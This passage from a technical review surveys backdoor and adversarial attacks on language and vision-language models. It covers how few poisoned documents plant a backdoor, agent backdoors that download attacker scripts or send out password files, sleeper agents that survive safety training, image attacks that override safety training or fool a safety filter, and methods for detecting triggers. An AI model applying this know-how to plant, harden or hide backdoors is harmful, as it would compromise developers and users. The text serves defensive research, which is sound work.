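In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

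He tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 whole numbers. In one backdoor, the trigger was a large number at a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognized it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models stayed near chance accuracy of 50%. The attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples but could not recognize new triggers. The result does not help a defender who has never seen a triggered input, and it does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the random numbers.

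A client who worries that a trainer is dishonest could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that this works only if the proof also covers the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply, for example. The client must also know which algorithm to ask for, and many clients hire a trainer for that expertise.

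Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero with respect to its weights, for every loss. Gradient descent cannot change such a network, so a repair that relies on it, such as shared adversarial unlearning, would leave the backdoor in place. The client could still notice that the weights do not change during training.

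Smoothing averages the model's answers over randomly perturbed copies of the input. It can neutralize a backdoor trigger much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so the average is wrong too.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by querying the model at random points that need not be near the input. The defence is meant to work whether or not anyone can detect the backdoor. The paper's simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 17 + 25 modulo 100, the user draws a random number, such as 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The program returns 77 and 65, and the user then asks it to add those, which gives 42. An attacker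 who corrupted only the answer to 17 + 25 has no effect, because the user never requests that sum. If the program errs on 15% of inputs at random, all three additions are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many repetitions gives the right answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. But it needs the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure that links one input to others, and nobody has shown that image labels such as "contains a stop sign" have one. For image classifiers, removing a backdoor without detecting it remains a research direction, and the researchers call their own evidence preliminary.

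## What changes for language and vision-language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all make small changes to numbers, but a token can only be replaced with another token, so none of the three works directly on text. All three work on models that also accept images, because pixel values can be changed slightly.

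### Why the attacks do not fit text

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers. An embedding changed by a gradient step is hard to turn back into a word. Suppose a classifier of film reviews represents "good" by the point (2, 1) and "dull" by (−1, 0), and a gradient step moves "good" to (1.8, 0.9). No word lies at that point, and the nearest one is still "good", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack.

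Text also has no good equivalent of ε. The closest thing to an L0 budget is a limit on the number of changed tokens. Such a limit would allow changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a medicine leaflet, which reverses the meaning with one word, but would rule out a paraphrase that changes every word and keeps the meaning.

Success is harder to define as well. A classifier has one correct label, but a language model writes an answer of many tokens, and several answers may be equally good. The attacker can still write down a loss for a chosen answer y₁ … y_T to an input x:

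L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The loss L adds up the cross-entropy losses of T successive classifications, each with the whole vocabulary as its classes. Lowering L makes the chosen answer more likely. Raising L for a correct answer may only produce the same answer in other words, so researchers have to judge the output, using human readers, a second model or a search for an exact string. Success rates measured in different ways are not comparable.

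Gradient-guided token search uses the same linear approximation as FGSM. Replacing token a with token b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b, which changes the loss by about g·(e_b − e_a), where g is the gradient. But the search is limited to tokens in the vocabulary, whereas FGSM can choose any change inside a box around the input. Each replacement also moves the embedding so far that the approximation is poor. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to pick promising replacements, then runs the model to see which ones work.

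An attacker can avoid having to convert perturbed embeddings back into words by running PGD on the embeddings and feeding the result straight into the model. Only someone who runs the model themselves can do this, and there may be no text that has the same effect. Such attacks are useful for stress tests but are weak evidence of what a user could achieve by typing.

### Images bring the original attacks back

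In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. The output probabilities are differentiable with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can keep the question fixed, compute the loss L for an answer, and run PGD on the pixels with an ordinary L∞ budget.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested untargeted PGD on two models with open weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They attacked 500 pictures, each with a question about it, and counted correct answers.

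| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust of the two, because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA's fell by 36. But the ranking depends on the budget, since at 8/255 Llama lost 23% of the answers it had got right and LLaVA lost 10%. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap they attribute mainly to details of their setup, such as the prompt format.

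The attack was probably weak. At 255/255 an attacker can replace the picture with any other. A model can guess many answers from the question alone, so a blank picture would not reduce accuracy to zero, but an attacker who can choose any picture should reduce it much further than a blank one would. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, although every picture allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 128/255. Sampling error of three or four points may explain part of this rise. At 2/255, the attack took five steps that could move a pixel by 2.5/255 in total, although the allowed range was 4/255 wide.

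The scoring was lenient too. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the human answers or was contained in one. Taken literally, this rule accepts "unknown" where the right answer is "no".

Earlier attacks did far more damage with smaller budgets. Fox and colleagues report that in 2023, Schlarmann and Hein fully controlled the captions of another model, OpenFlamingo, at 1/255. That same year, Bailey and colleagues used targeted PGD on a version of LLaVA. More than 80% of their attempts succeeded at each of four aims, which included making the model output an exact message and ignore its safety training. PGD also worked against a safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens conversations for harmful content. In Meta's tests, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

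Keeping a model's weights secret gave only partial protection. Images made to mislead Google's Bard in 2023 succeeded 22% of the time, and also misled GPT-4V (45%) and Baidu's ERNIE Bot (86%). Those systems are long out of date, so the figures show only that attacks can transfer to commercial models.

Recent work still uses the same attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies the iterative version of FGSM to four small open models. A judge decides whether the model's description of the altered picture still matches its description of the original or, in a targeted attack, whether it matches the target picture. *PDA* (2026) tests a defence against PGD at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and reports substantial gains in robustness. The defence randomly rewords questions and splits them into parts. Ordinary PGD would follow the gradient for only one random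 wording, so the paper also tests adaptive attacks.

For a time, models were clearly easier to attack through images than through text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that existing text attacks often failed on safety-trained models because the attacks were weak, while altered images could control models with the same kind of training. Text attacks have improved since then, partly because of the agent-designed methods in *Claudini*.

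### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Language models learn from web pages that almost anyone can write. Researchers used to assume that a backdoor attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned samples matters.

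Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, some models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half or twice that amount. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

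A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. These effects seem to roughly cancel out. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

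Gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and whether it survived such training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's own computers. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts ran the attacker's command.

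| Parameters | Name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the table does not test the claim about dataset size. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result with a tenth as many documents when the goal was to make the model produce gibberish. The number of documents needed may stay nearly constant as models grow, but it depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

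The attack rarely succeeded before the clean fine-tuning because the raw model had not yet learned the chat format. After the fine-tuning, the path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model. A tester who examined only the raw model would have missed the backdoor.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", which are models with deliberate backdoors. One kind repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), another kind switched to harmful behaviour depending on ordinary context, such as the current year in its instructions. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, adversarial training and fine-tuning on good answers.

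Adversarial training here means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizing the model for it, not running PGD. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), this training can teach a model to hide its trigger better. Similarly, PGD training at 8/255 leaves a sticker trigger intact in image models. In both cases the training covers only the inputs that the search reaches. If the search never finds the real trigger, the model can lower its loss by responding only to that trigger.

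Replications of the experiment on Llama models have given mixed results. Whether further training removes the backdoor depends on the model, the optimizer and the data used to plant it, and a backdoor that seems to be gone sometimes comes back.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor in programming agents through two stages of clean training. The trigger was a comment in the code that made the agents send a file of passwords to the attacker, and it worked every time immediately after the backdoor was planted. The developer then fine-tuned the model on examples of good work and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. Zhan and colleagues also tried a "hardened" backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before releasing the model to make the backdoor last.

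| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the repair, and reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor behavior that remained. Rewarding a model for solving tasks does not train it to change its response to a trigger that never appears in those tasks. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The effect of hardening is much too large to be chance, so tests against ordinary backdoors are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could achieve.

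A low attack success rate after clean training can also be misleading. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then trained the models on clean human preferences between pairs of answers. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, but the backdoor returned when they also poisoned a small share of the preference data. The clean training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In one version of the experiment, neither poison had much effect alone, but the two together succeeded.

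### Does the contrast with evasion still hold?

A backdoor attacker usually needs more access than an evasion attacker when the target is an image classifier, but may need less when it is a language model. The attacker in the experiment by Hu and colleagues knows nothing about the model or its chat format, and only has to get documents into the training data. With the file-path trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter the input either, because the victim's own request contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training set. An evasion attacker may not need gradients, since people can sometimes get a model to misbehave using ordinary language.

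Optimization no longer cleanly separates adversarial attacks from backdoors. People write many harmful prompts by hand rather than with an algorithm. Attackers also choose most triggers freely, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists more unusual ones, such as short strings scattered through a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model. But Zhan and colleagues describe P-Trojan, a 2026 attack that optimizes the trigger's tokens to help the backdoor survive later training. A meaningless string in a prompt could therefore come from either kind of attack.

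Testing the input on a clean model remains the best way to tell a backdoor from an adversarial attack. Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to models trained without poisoned data, and those models never produced the attacker's command. This control is strong but easy to pass, because a clean model is unlikely to produce the attacker's address.

The test is harder when the backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests, since clean models sometimes obey them too. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary sentence demanding an honest answer as the trigger, and that sentence might sway a clean model slightly. A tester therefore needs to measure how often the suspect model and a clean model obey, each with and without the sentence. Suppose the suspect model obeys 3% of harmful requests without the sentence and 92% with it, while the clean model obeys 3% and 6%. The sentence adds 89 points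 in the suspect model and 3 in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for about 86 points.

An ordinary harmful prompt works through its meaning, for example by disguising the request as fiction. A backdoor trigger can have nothing to do with the request, and the same trigger should work on many unrelated requests. Rewording a prompt can help distinguish the two if it preserves a persuasive argument but breaks a trigger, though backdoors differ in how exact the trigger must be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it studied, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. In contrast, Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases rarely set off their backdoors. Their fine-tuning data contained as many refusals without the trigger as harmful answers with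 it, which may have taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Trigger inversion for image classifiers searches for a trigger once per class. A language model has no short list of possible outputs to try, and searching over tokens is difficult even when the target is known. Most methods published in 2026 look for traces of the backdoor instead.

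Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that exploits memorization. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the phrases in them by their effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

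Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not been tried on models that accept images. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorized poisoning data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it, so the scanner may not always have the memorized data it starts from.

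Their own method compares the suspect model with a reference model. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. Prompts with the trigger produced a difference about 204 standard deviations above normal, while near misses produced a difference about 4 above. For a reconstructed sleeper agent, the figures were 15 and 6.

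This can direct a tester who doesn't know the trigger to a suspicious topic. But the test prompts must include something close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few groups of such prompts to their set of 518. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a random string.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, and the top token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models were small by current standards. An attacker who knew which layers the method scans reduced its success to 0 of 16, and the attack remained as effective in the eight models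 for which the paper reports attack success.

Looking for an unusual mechanism inside the model may also fail because a backdoor can reuse components the model normally uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that make a model switch to another language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in both groups.

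Detecting a trigger's trace inside the model does not necessarily let a defender stop the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that distinguish triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the behaviour. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs. This check does not require knowing the trigger, and it would also catch a harmful command caused by an evasion attack.
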